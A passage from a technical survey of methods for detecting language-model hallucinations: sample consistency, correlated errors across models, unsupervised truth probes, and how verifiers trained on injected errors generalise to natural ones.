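A third who agrees raises it to about 99 per cent. Independent witnesses don't have to be very reliable for their agreement to raise the probability. Two who are each right only 30 per cent of the time bring it to 62 per cent when they agree. But they must have some credibility of their own. If *r* is 0.1, each witness does no better than picking a suspect at random, and the probability stays at 10 per cent however many of them agree.

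The witnesses must also be independent. If the second always repeats the first, the probability that they are right when they agree stays at 50 per cent. If the second repeats the first half the time and otherwise testifies independently, it is 59 per cent. A shared source of error can have a similar effect without any copying. If one innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that every mistaken witness names him, two witnesses with *r* = 0.5 who agree are right only half the time.

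Sentences in one response depend heavily on each other. If a model has written that someone was born in 1931, it computes "turned 40 in 1971" from that, so the second date is no more reliable than the first. In a propagated injection, where later lines are edited to agree with an inserted error, their coherence is evidence of careful editing and doesn't make the original claim more credible.

### Samples from one model

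A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, as in the example of Kalai's birthday.

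This kind of consistency check can expose an error that no reading of a single response would reveal. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested it on six open models with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy effectively detected extrinsic hallucinations, which they define relative to the training data and tested with questions about Wikipedia facts and invented entities. It generally failed on intrinsic ones, which they tested with passages that lacked the answer, contradicted themselves or departed from known facts. A model that fills a gap in a passage may well fill it the same way in every sample. Comparing samples therefore tends to catch some of the errors that need outside knowledge, but to miss errors that a comparison with the prompt could catch.

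Consistency checking also fails on outside-knowledge errors when the model has a stable false belief. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these *self-consistent errors*. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, a moderate level of randomness. They labeled an error self-consistent if the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

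The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers trivia, and SciQ, which covers science. Across Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore reveals a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

Tan and colleagues then measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on both question sets.

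| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does so badly on the self-consistent errors partly because of how they were chosen. Tan and colleagues selected them because samples agreed, and semantic entropy measures that same agreement. Scores below 0.5 are to be expected if right answers sometimes vary and these errors almost never do. The other detectors also did worse on the self-consistent errors, which is better evidence because they don't depend on comparing samples.

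The second model processed the first one's answer, and a small classifier was trained to judge the answer from the second model's activations. This helped, though perhaps mainly because the second model held more knowledge. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a classifier using Qwen2.5-7B's own activations scored 0.825. A classifier using only Llama3.1-70B's activations scored 0.874, and one using only those of Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.869. Classifiers using only the activations of 3-billion-parameter models scored about 0.81, but adding these models to the original classifier still raised its score slightly.

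How often an answer is wrong when a model's samples largely agree on it depends on the model and the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had drawn from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases, only slightly below the 52 per cent error rate across all cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often, but its majority answer was then more likely to be right, with an error rate of 28 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

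Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer in all three orders for only 35 per cent of questions. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. Agreement still correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping once the samples agreed cut the number of samples by 60 per cent without raising the error rate. Agreement is therefore a reasonable way to decide how much computing a question needs, but a risky basis for accepting an answer or for the majority-vote rewards that some developers use in training.

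### Agreement between different models

A second model can help catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Tan and colleagues found encouragingly little overlap. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Llama3.1-70B is five times as large and may have answered many of those questions correctly, so the figure does not measure how often two models agree when both are wrong.

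Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured that directly on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. These results are compatible with the 9.6 per cent. For example, the overlap would be 9.6 per cent if a second model correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions the first got wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 48 per cent of the rest.

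Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share errors. If two models are each right half the time, both are right as often as both are wrong. If they also choose the same wrong answer in a share *s* of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right with probability 1/(1 + *s*), which is 75 per cent when *s* is one-third and 62.5 per cent when *s* is 0.6.

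Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. More accurate models may share more errors because they have stopped making careless mistakes and fail mainly on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

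More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to 6 of the 12 they both missed, which was not statistically significant. All four models missed the same six questions, but Ding warns that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabeled.

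Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because every model sees the same tempting options. Open-ended answers give models more room to differ. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines code in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. More than one model invented the same item in 55 per cent of the hallucinations that involved modules, but in only 25 per cent of the others. So models can invent the same thing without being shown it, though how often they do depends heavily on what they are inventing. *HalluScore* (2026) measures how much models overlap in the questions they hallucinate on, whether or not they give the same false answer. Two DeepSeek models had an overlap of 65.8 per cent, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35 per cent.

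Choosing models that differ should help if we can measure the right kind of difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they compressed the answers separately and together, because texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together. They adjusted for how often each character code occurred, so that the remaining distance between the two models' answers reflected the order of the text. They also measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

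This score was 0.167 for the most similar models and 0.086 for the least similar. Distance in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). The correction for chance also hides some shared error, because Tieman and Markou estimated chance for each question partly from how often the other 36 models, when wrong, gave the same answer. If a misconception were common to all 38 models, most of the agreement it caused would count as chance. The score therefore shows which pairs are more independent than others, but even a pair with a low score could share misconceptions that every model has.

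### Searching for truth with consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows from its internal activations, without using labels or the model's own answers. They reasoned that truth obeys rules that few other features of a model would. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

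1. Each yes-no question becomes two statements, *x*⁺ with the answer "Yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "No".
2. The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" activation and do the same for "No", to remove the trace of the word itself.
3. A small classifier, called a probe, turns each activation into a number *p* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.
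4. Training adjusts the probe to minimise [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}², averaged over the questions.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make it zero by always returning 0.5, so the second term rewards the probe for pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Over ten datasets and five models, the probe's answers were 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

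The training objective does not determine which of a probe's outputs means "true" and which means "false". If a probe satisfies both terms of the objective perfectly, it still does when the two outputs are swapped. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct version without labels.

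In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the objective leaves much more undetermined than the direction. Suppose a probe returns *p*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the objective are zero. The probe satisfies the objective perfectly, though its output has no connection with truth. The same construction works for any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, under a symmetric version of the objective, for any probe and any other way of classifying the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

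The proofs show that such probes exist. They don't show that training will find them or that a simple probe can compute the same outputs from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with film reviews, which the probe was meant to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs of contrast-consistent search, the probe instead separated the two words perfectly.

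In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of each review from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In another, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the probes matched her answers on that topic while classifying other topics well. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film-review test the probe may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, without representing the opinion itself.

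They also found that contrast-consistent search mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that ignores the consistency rules. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search therefore probably came more from using paired statements than from requiring their probabilities to add up to one.

One could add more consistency rules, for example about conjunctions or implications. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this would exclude arbitrary features such as "Banana", but that people's beliefs would be harder to exclude. A model that predicts human text needs to represent what many different people believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as another's. Burns has suggested that only a few of a model's features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since it could include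 the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Probes trained on labeled answers worked well in all of their experiments, but labeling requires someone who already knows the answers. The labeled answers must also include some that Alice gets wrong, so that the probe can distinguish the truth from her opinion.

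## What a verifier can learn from injected errors

Two loss functions are common for training verifiers on injected errors. A reward model that compares whole responses usually has a pairwise loss, also called the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) to the correct response to prompt *x* and *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) to the altered copy, and training minimises

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

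Here σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)) converts the difference *d* between the scores into a probability that the first response is the correct one. The loss is about 0.69 (ln 2) when the scores are equal, and about 0.02 when the correct response scores 4 points higher.

A process reward model is usually trained with the stepwise cross-entropy loss described earlier, which compares each step's score with its label, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong.

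Neither loss depends on why a response is wrong. "144/12 = 14" and "a gross is 120" get the same label, although the first is an arithmetic error and the second misstates a fact. A verifier lowers the loss by using any feature that differs between correct and altered responses.

Suppose a simplified verifier's score is a weighted sum of features. Let Δ_i be the value of feature *i* in the correct response minus its value in the altered copy, and let *d* be the same difference in score. Each training step on the pairwise loss changes the weight of feature *i* in proportion to (1 − σ(*d*))Δ_i, so a pair doesn't change the weight of a feature that has the same value in both responses. The factor 1 − σ(*d*) falls from 0.5 when *d* = 0 to 0.018 when *d* = 4, so once one feature makes *d* large, the pair does little to train any other. Real verifiers compute their features in many layers, but the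 same two effects should appear.

### Contradictions, editing traces and remembered facts

At least three features can distinguish an injected error from the original. One is contradiction. For example, an error that isn't carried through to the later lines conflicts with them. A verifier that relies on contradiction is checking consistency.

A verifier can also learn to rely on injection artefacts, such as an odd word or the shorter length that Rao and colleagues found in answers with injected hallucinations. Such a verifier is detecting editing, so it would reject a true sentence edited in the same way and accept a false one that a model had written without being asked to.

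The third is conflict with parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the verifier's weights. If those facts include that a gross is 144, the verifier can give a lower score to a response that uses 120. Its scores would then track truth, at least for the facts it has stored.

All three can fit the same training data, and the injection method affects which of them get any weight. A well-propagated error makes Δ close to zero for contradiction. Having the same model rewrite both the true and the false version should bring Δ close to zero for artefacts too. Suppose 60 per cent of the pairs contain a contradiction, and the verifier learns to find every contradiction but nothing else. Its loss is then nearly zero on those pairs and 0.69 on the others, an average of about 0.28. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the consistent pairs, so further training will favour whatever separates the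 true version from the false one in those pairs.

### Facts the verifier does not know

If the verifier doesn't know a fact and the false version is internally consistent, it can't use contradiction or parametric knowledge to tell the true version from the false one. It can only rely on artefacts or memorise the item. Memorising one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, so without artefacts, the verifier's accuracy on new facts of this kind would stay at 50 per cent.

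Under the cross-entropy loss, a verifier can also settle for giving every unfamiliar claim the same score. If a share *s* of the unfamiliar claims in the training data are true, the constant score with the lowest loss is *s*. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that reward models behave much like this. They trained Llama 2 7B on general-knowledge and trivia questions to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. In one version of the data, all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, and in another they were all wrong.

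As the test questions became less familiar, the scores of the reward model trained on correct unfamiliar answers moved towards 1 for both right and wrong answers. The scores of the model trained on wrong unfamiliar answers moved towards 0. So on unfamiliar questions, the scores followed the labels of the unfamiliar training examples and depended little on whether the answer was right.

Kang and colleagues argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates when the score is a reward. Overestimates train a policy to invent more details, while underestimates train it to leave out some details that the reward model can't judge. They call a reward model *conservative* if it avoids overestimating on unfamiliar inputs. To build one, they label responses sampled from the same pretrained model that they will turn into the reward model. Where that model lacks knowledge, its responses are mostly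 false, so the unfamiliar examples mostly get low labels.

They tested this on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. To label the training responses, an automatic fact-checker retrieved evidence and gave 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They trained the conservative reward model on Llama 2 7B's responses and a standard one on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts. They then trained the policy, also Llama 2 7B, on scores from one of the two reward models.

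| Task | True facts, no reward model | True facts, standard reward model | True facts, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from fewer false ones. Conservatism may not explain the whole difference, because Llama 2 7B's responses also resemble the policy's own writing more closely than GPT-3.5's do, which could make a reward model trained on them more accurate in general.

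Error injection tends to produce training data that teach a verifier to favor unfamiliar claims. The editor starts from a correct response, often by a person or a stronger model, so the data contain true claims that are unfamiliar to the verifier, all labeled correct. Under the scoring above, a claim with probability *s* of being true is worth 2*s* − 3(1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 3 points on average, which is positive when *s* is above 0.6. If 70 per cent of the unfamiliar claims in training were true, a reward model that fell back on the average would award half a point for every unfamiliar claim, whether true or invented. If the data included one false copy of each true claim, *s* would be 0.5 and the model would deduct half a point instead.

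The pairwise loss doesn't determine this level, because each injected pair compares one birthday with another, not with a missing one. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still score a response with a made-up date above one that leaves the date out. In a separate test by Kang and colleagues, the policy guessed on unfamiliar trivia questions when "I don't know" was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and increasingly answered "I don't know" when that answer carried no penalty.

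### Training a verifier to use what it knows

Error injection looks much more promising if the verifier doesn't have to learn facts from the training pairs. Pretraining has already taught it a huge number of facts, so hard negatives only have to teach it to use them. On this view, propagated errors are the ideal training data because the verifier can't find them just by looking for contradictions.

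The loss gives this view some support. Suppose a developer has 10,000 propagated pairs without artefacts, all about facts that the base model knows. Memorising them would take about 10,000 separate adjustments. Training should therefore favour a single rule that fits them all, which is to lower the score of any claim that conflicts with what the model recalls. This rule would also work on known facts outside the training set. There is also evidence that a little training can draw on information that a model does not use in its answers. The probes that Burns and colleagues trained with labels were more accurate than the models' own answers, although some of the tasks, such as classifying film reviews, tested reading more than factual knowledge.

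A prompting method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) relies on the same idea. A model drafts a response, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them independently and then revises. The revision helps because the model can correctly answer questions about some of the facts its draft got wrong. But models tended to repeat their earlier hallucinations when the draft was in context as they answered. A verifier has to read the response it scores, so a coherent false passage might cause it to misjudge a fact it would get right if asked directly.

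*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) found that a model that often writes false statements can still be good at checking facts. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 wrote the least factual text of the four models tested. People judged only 10 per cent of the sentences in its paragraphs about Wikipedia topics factual, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-3.5. Yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT at judging claims from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a set of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. It also did best on FM2, a harder set whose claims come from an adversarial game.

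That result depends on retrieved evidence, as the accuracy figures show.

| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 on FEVER | ChatGPT on FEVER | FLAN-T5 on FM2 | ChatGPT on FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten retrieved passages | 93.8% | 92.8% | 82.0% | 79.1% |
| None | 74.4% | 82.0% | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| One false sentence | 9.4% | 24.0% | 3.4% | 28.2% |

In the last row, Guan and colleagues supplied a sentence that contradicted the claim if the claim was true and restated it if it was false. Both models mostly followed the sentence, and FLAN-T5 almost always did. FLAN-T5's high score with retrieved passages is therefore mainly evidence that it compares texts well. The scores without evidence are closer to a test of stored knowledge. About half of the claims in each set were true, so these scores are better than chance for both models, but only slightly better on FM2.

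Guan and colleagues prompted the models rather than training them on hard negatives, so these results don't refute the optimistic view. They do suggest that a developer who wants to train a verifier to track truth should first test the base model on each fact and keep only the pairs about facts it gets right. Pairs about other facts can only teach the verifier to memorise or to detect artefacts, and a verifier that has learned to detect artefacts will also rely on them when it judges facts the base model got right.

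### Wording that gives the label away

FEVER's false claims are a form of injected error, and their wording contains artefacts that help a model guess the label. The task is to decide whether supplied evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the claim alone. It classified 61.7 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent for always choosing the same label. Annotators had often made a claim false by negating it. In the training data, 83 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 88 per cent of the occurrences of "failed to".

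BERT might also have recognised false claims using facts it learned in pretraining. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3 per cent with pretrained word representations and 54.1 per cent with random ones, so most of its advantage over chance didn't depend on prior knowledge. The comparison is only suggestive for BERT, because pretraining on Wikipedia supplies many more facts than word representations can hold.

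RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, had the same problem. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that when RoBERTa only had to separate supported from refuted claims, it reached 79.1 per cent from the claims alone and 92.2 per cent with the evidence. The paper attributes the bias in FEVER to the synthetic way the claims were made.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which a model can't predict the answer from the claim alone. For each of 239 pairs of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that stated a contrary fact, such as "Tim Roth is an American actor" with matching evidence. They combined the claims and evidence in all four ways, so that one piece of evidence supported each claim and the other refuted it. BERT scored 86.2 per cent on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3 per cent on the new test.

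That fall could come from the verifier's own knowledge as well as from artefacts. Tim Roth is really English, so a verifier that relied on what it knew instead of the evidence would also get some of the new cases wrong. The test measures how far a verifier ignores the evidence, whether because of wording or recall. Training can partly correct this. Schuster and colleagues raised BERT's score to 61.6 per cent by giving more weight to training examples that broke the pattern, and a method in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) gained 9.8 points on the symmetric set.

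A detector may learn little from injected errors once their artefacts are removed. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a large neural detector that classifies news articles by their style. They made false versions of *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding the same number elsewhere, so that the detector couldn't identify the false versions by counting negations. After training on such examples, it was 53 per cent accurate with two changes per article and 65 per cent accurate with ten. The labels were imperfect because some of the added negations didn't change the meaning.

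In another test, a language model added an answer to a news article, and the detector had to say whether the answer was true. It was right 71 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent on short false answers. Length was one of the cues, because an answer with more claims is more likely to contain a false one. The same type of detector was much better at recognising machine-written text, with 95 per cent accuracy on articles that contained a single machine-written sentence. On the true-or-false task, one volunteer without reference works reached an F1 of 0.68, and another who could look things up reached 0.84. Two people are too few to measure the effect of looking things up, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the style of a text is a poor guide to its truth.

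A policy writes its true and false claims in much the same style, and nobody has edited either. An editing artefact that perfectly identifies injected errors could therefore be useless for detecting the policy's natural errors.

### From injected errors to natural ones

FactCC, the summary checker from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, was trained on about a million sentences, half of them altered by swaps and negations. On 503 sentences from real summarization systems, its balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent sentences equal weight, was 74 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a similar model trained on FEVER. Most of its mistakes involved errors of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to write as a swapping rule. The evidence is also thin, because only 62 of the 503 sentences are inconsistent, according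 to *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022). Misjudging one of them changes the balanced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested how well detectors trained on injected errors find natural ones. They used two kinds of injected error: FactCC's swaps, and a language model's low-ranked paraphrases, which are more likely to contain mistakes than high-ranked ones. Detectors trained on either kind were more than 90 per cent accurate on new errors of the same kind. On natural errors in summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the best detector scored 76.7 per cent. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the detectors scored between 50.9 and 54.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

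The BBC summaries contained different errors from the ones in training. About 60 per cent of the errors that Goyal and Durrett found in them were extrinsic, whereas FactCC's swaps take the wrong name or number from the article itself, so they rarely add anything that the article lacks. Natural errors were better training data only when they came from the same kind of summary. Training on 2,000 BBC summaries with human labels raised the scores to between 65.6 and 78.7 per cent, but the best of these detectors scored only 55.9 per cent on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries.

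The detectors had the source article and only had to decide whether it supported the summary, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures. They had learned to recognise particular kinds of edit rather than to check consistency more generally. FactCC and its rivals were small models by current standards, but size alone may not close the gap between injected and natural errors. FormalRx-8B, a 2026 verifier, also did much worse on natural errors than on injected ones, although so did its base model.

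CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, found a similar loss with probes of a model's internal activations. They collected natural errors by having Llama 2 13B summarize news, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. They trained some probes on these errors and others on injected errors, then measured the probes' F1 scores.

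| Task | Injected errors, after training on injected | Natural errors, after training on injected | Natural errors, after training on natural | Natural errors, tuned coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The last column gives the best score achievable by flagging responses at random, which is high where errors are common. On restaurant descriptions, a probe that was almost perfect on injected errors did no better than random flagging on natural ones.

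The injected errors for conversations and restaurants should have been unusually free of artefacts, because CH-Wang and colleagues changed the supplied fact or attributes and left the human-written response unchanged. But the natural errors were in text by Llama, and the probes for injected errors were trained only on human responses. That difference may account for part of the loss. All of the errors were also departures from a supplied source, so the experiment, like those on summaries, provides no direct evidence about errors in recalled facts.

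### What each hypothesis predicts

A verifier can score well on held-out injected errors by detecting contradictions, editing artefacts or conflicts with its parametric knowledge. Four other tests would give different results depending on which of these it has learned to detect. The first uses natural errors. The second uses propagated errors from the same injection method as the training data, chosen so that the rest of the text doesn't determine the edited detail. The third uses consistent false statements about facts the verifier knows, and the fourth uses consistent false statements about facts it doesn't know. In the last two tests, the same editor should write both the true and the false versions so that the verifier can't use artefacts to tell them apart.

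| What the verifier has learned | Natural errors | Propagated errors | Facts it knows | Facts it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find contradictions | Catches inconsistency errors only | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| To find injection artefacts | Near chance | Well above chance if the editing leaves traces | Near chance | Near chance |
| To compare claims with parametric knowledge | Catches errors about facts it knows | Above chance, but only where it knows the fact | Well above chance | Near chance |

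A gap in the verifier's performance between known and unknown facts is the clearest sign of truth-tracking, because neither of the other hypotheses predicts one. The tester has to establish which facts are known without using the verifier's scores. One way is to ask the base model each question before any training on injected errors and compare its answers with a reference work. Checking that repeated answers agree isn't enough, since a model can give the same wrong answer each time. The facts must also be absent from the training pairs, or memorised items will count as prior knowledge.

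Even then, known facts tend to be famous ones, so a verifier might simply prefer the more familiar statement. Popular misconceptions would help if the base model rejects them when asked, because the false version is the more familiar one.

A test that uses only propagated errors can't distinguish a verifier that has learned editing artefacts from one that uses knowledge, so it needs a control in which the editor makes changes that leave the response true. A verifier that has learned artefacts will reject these edited responses too. Most verifiers have probably learned some mixture, and their results will fall between the rows. Benchmarks in mathematics and logic can supply natural and propagated errors for process reward models, but comparing known with unknown facts requires a factual benchmark.

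## Evidence from verifiers of mathematical and logical reasoning

A verifier could score well on mathematics and logic just by checking consistency, so good scores there don't show whether it would catch an error that needs outside knowledge, such as a wrong birthday. Tests in these subjects can still show which parts of its input a verifier uses and whether training on injected errors prepares it for natural ones. A few studies also add false facts to the solutions or test verifiers on subjects such as law and medicine.

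### Scoring solutions without the question

If a reward model judges whether a solution answers the question, removing the question should make its scores less accurate. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four reward models for mathematics. Two were process reward models from the Skywork family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one scoring whole solutions and one scoring steps.

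Xu and colleagues altered the input and measured how much the score changed. They removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, or swapped the whole question for one from another problem. With the smaller Skywork model, removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping the question changed them more, and altering its numbers changed them more still, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

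Xu and colleagues then used the smaller Skywork model to choose among 4, 8 or 16 solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated for each problem in four benchmarks. With 4, 8 and 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.2, 66.2 and 66.5 per cent when the reward model's input included the question, and 65.3, 66.0 and 66.1 per cent when it didn't. They conclude that reward models mainly assess the coherence of a solution, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume.

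The differences are tiny partly because this reward model improves accuracy so little. Qwen averaged 64.4 per cent without the reward model. Choosing among 16 solutions added 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points. With four solutions, the gain was 1.8 points, and removing the question halved it. On one benchmark, MATH500, accuracy was slightly higher without the question at all three settings, which suggests that some of these differences are noise. The Llama reward models, which chose among solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model, produced larger gains, so removing the question could reduce accuracy by more.

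| Reward model | Solutions per problem | Accuracy with no reward model | With the right question | With no question | With another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scoring whole solutions | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, scoring steps | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

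The last column is evidence against the idea that reward models largely ignore the question. A model that ignored the question would make the same choices whichever question it received. But supplying the wrong question eliminated the entire gain from both Llama models and nearly all the gain from the larger Skywork model. The smaller Skywork model, which the paper uses for its main figures, kept about half of its gain, so it seems to rely on the question less.

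Removing the question does so little harm partly because solutions often restate it. A solution to the pencil problem might begin "There are 144 pencils and 12 pupils", from which a reader can reconstruct nearly all of the question. The question is needed only for errors that nothing else exposes, such as dividing the pencils among 15 pupils when the question mentions 12. If such errors are rare in the policy's solutions, even an ideal verifier would lose little accuracy without the question. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how rare they are, so the small loss may be due as much to the mix of errors as to how the reward models judge solutions.

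The strong effect of altered numbers also counts against the paper's conclusion. A correct solution for 12 pupils becomes wrong if the question is changed to mention 17, and a sound verifier should change its score. The results show that the reward model compared the numbers in the solution with those in the question, although Xu and colleagues report only the size of the score changes, not whether they were in the right direction.

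Removing half the steps hurt performance more. Without the second half of each solution, the smaller Skywork model's choices among 16 solutions averaged 64.6 per cent accuracy, almost the same as with no reward model. Xu and colleagues interpret this dependence on complete solutions as a sign of pattern recognition. They may be right, but half a solution gives any grader less information, and a reward model trained on complete solutions has rarely been given partial ones.

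The title contrasts consistency with causality, by which Xu and colleagues mean whether the solution follows from the question. In a mathematical problem, this is also a form of consistency, between the response and the prompt. These reward models seem to check both kinds of consistency, though the smallest model does so less reliably. None of the tests involved a false fact.

### Six types of injected error

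Li and colleagues did include false facts when they trained their verifiers. They injected six types of error into solutions to mathematical problems:

- In a *context inconsistency*, a step misstates something in the question.
- In a *logical inconsistency*, a step conflicts with an earlier step.
- In an *instruction inconsistency*, a step disregards a request, for example by giving 0.25 when the user asked for a fraction.
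- A *calculation error* is a wrong result, such as 2 × (4 + 3) = 16.
- A *factual inconsistency* contradicts a known fact, for example by making a mile 1.5 kilometres.
- A *fabrication* cites something that no one can verify, such as an invented theorem.

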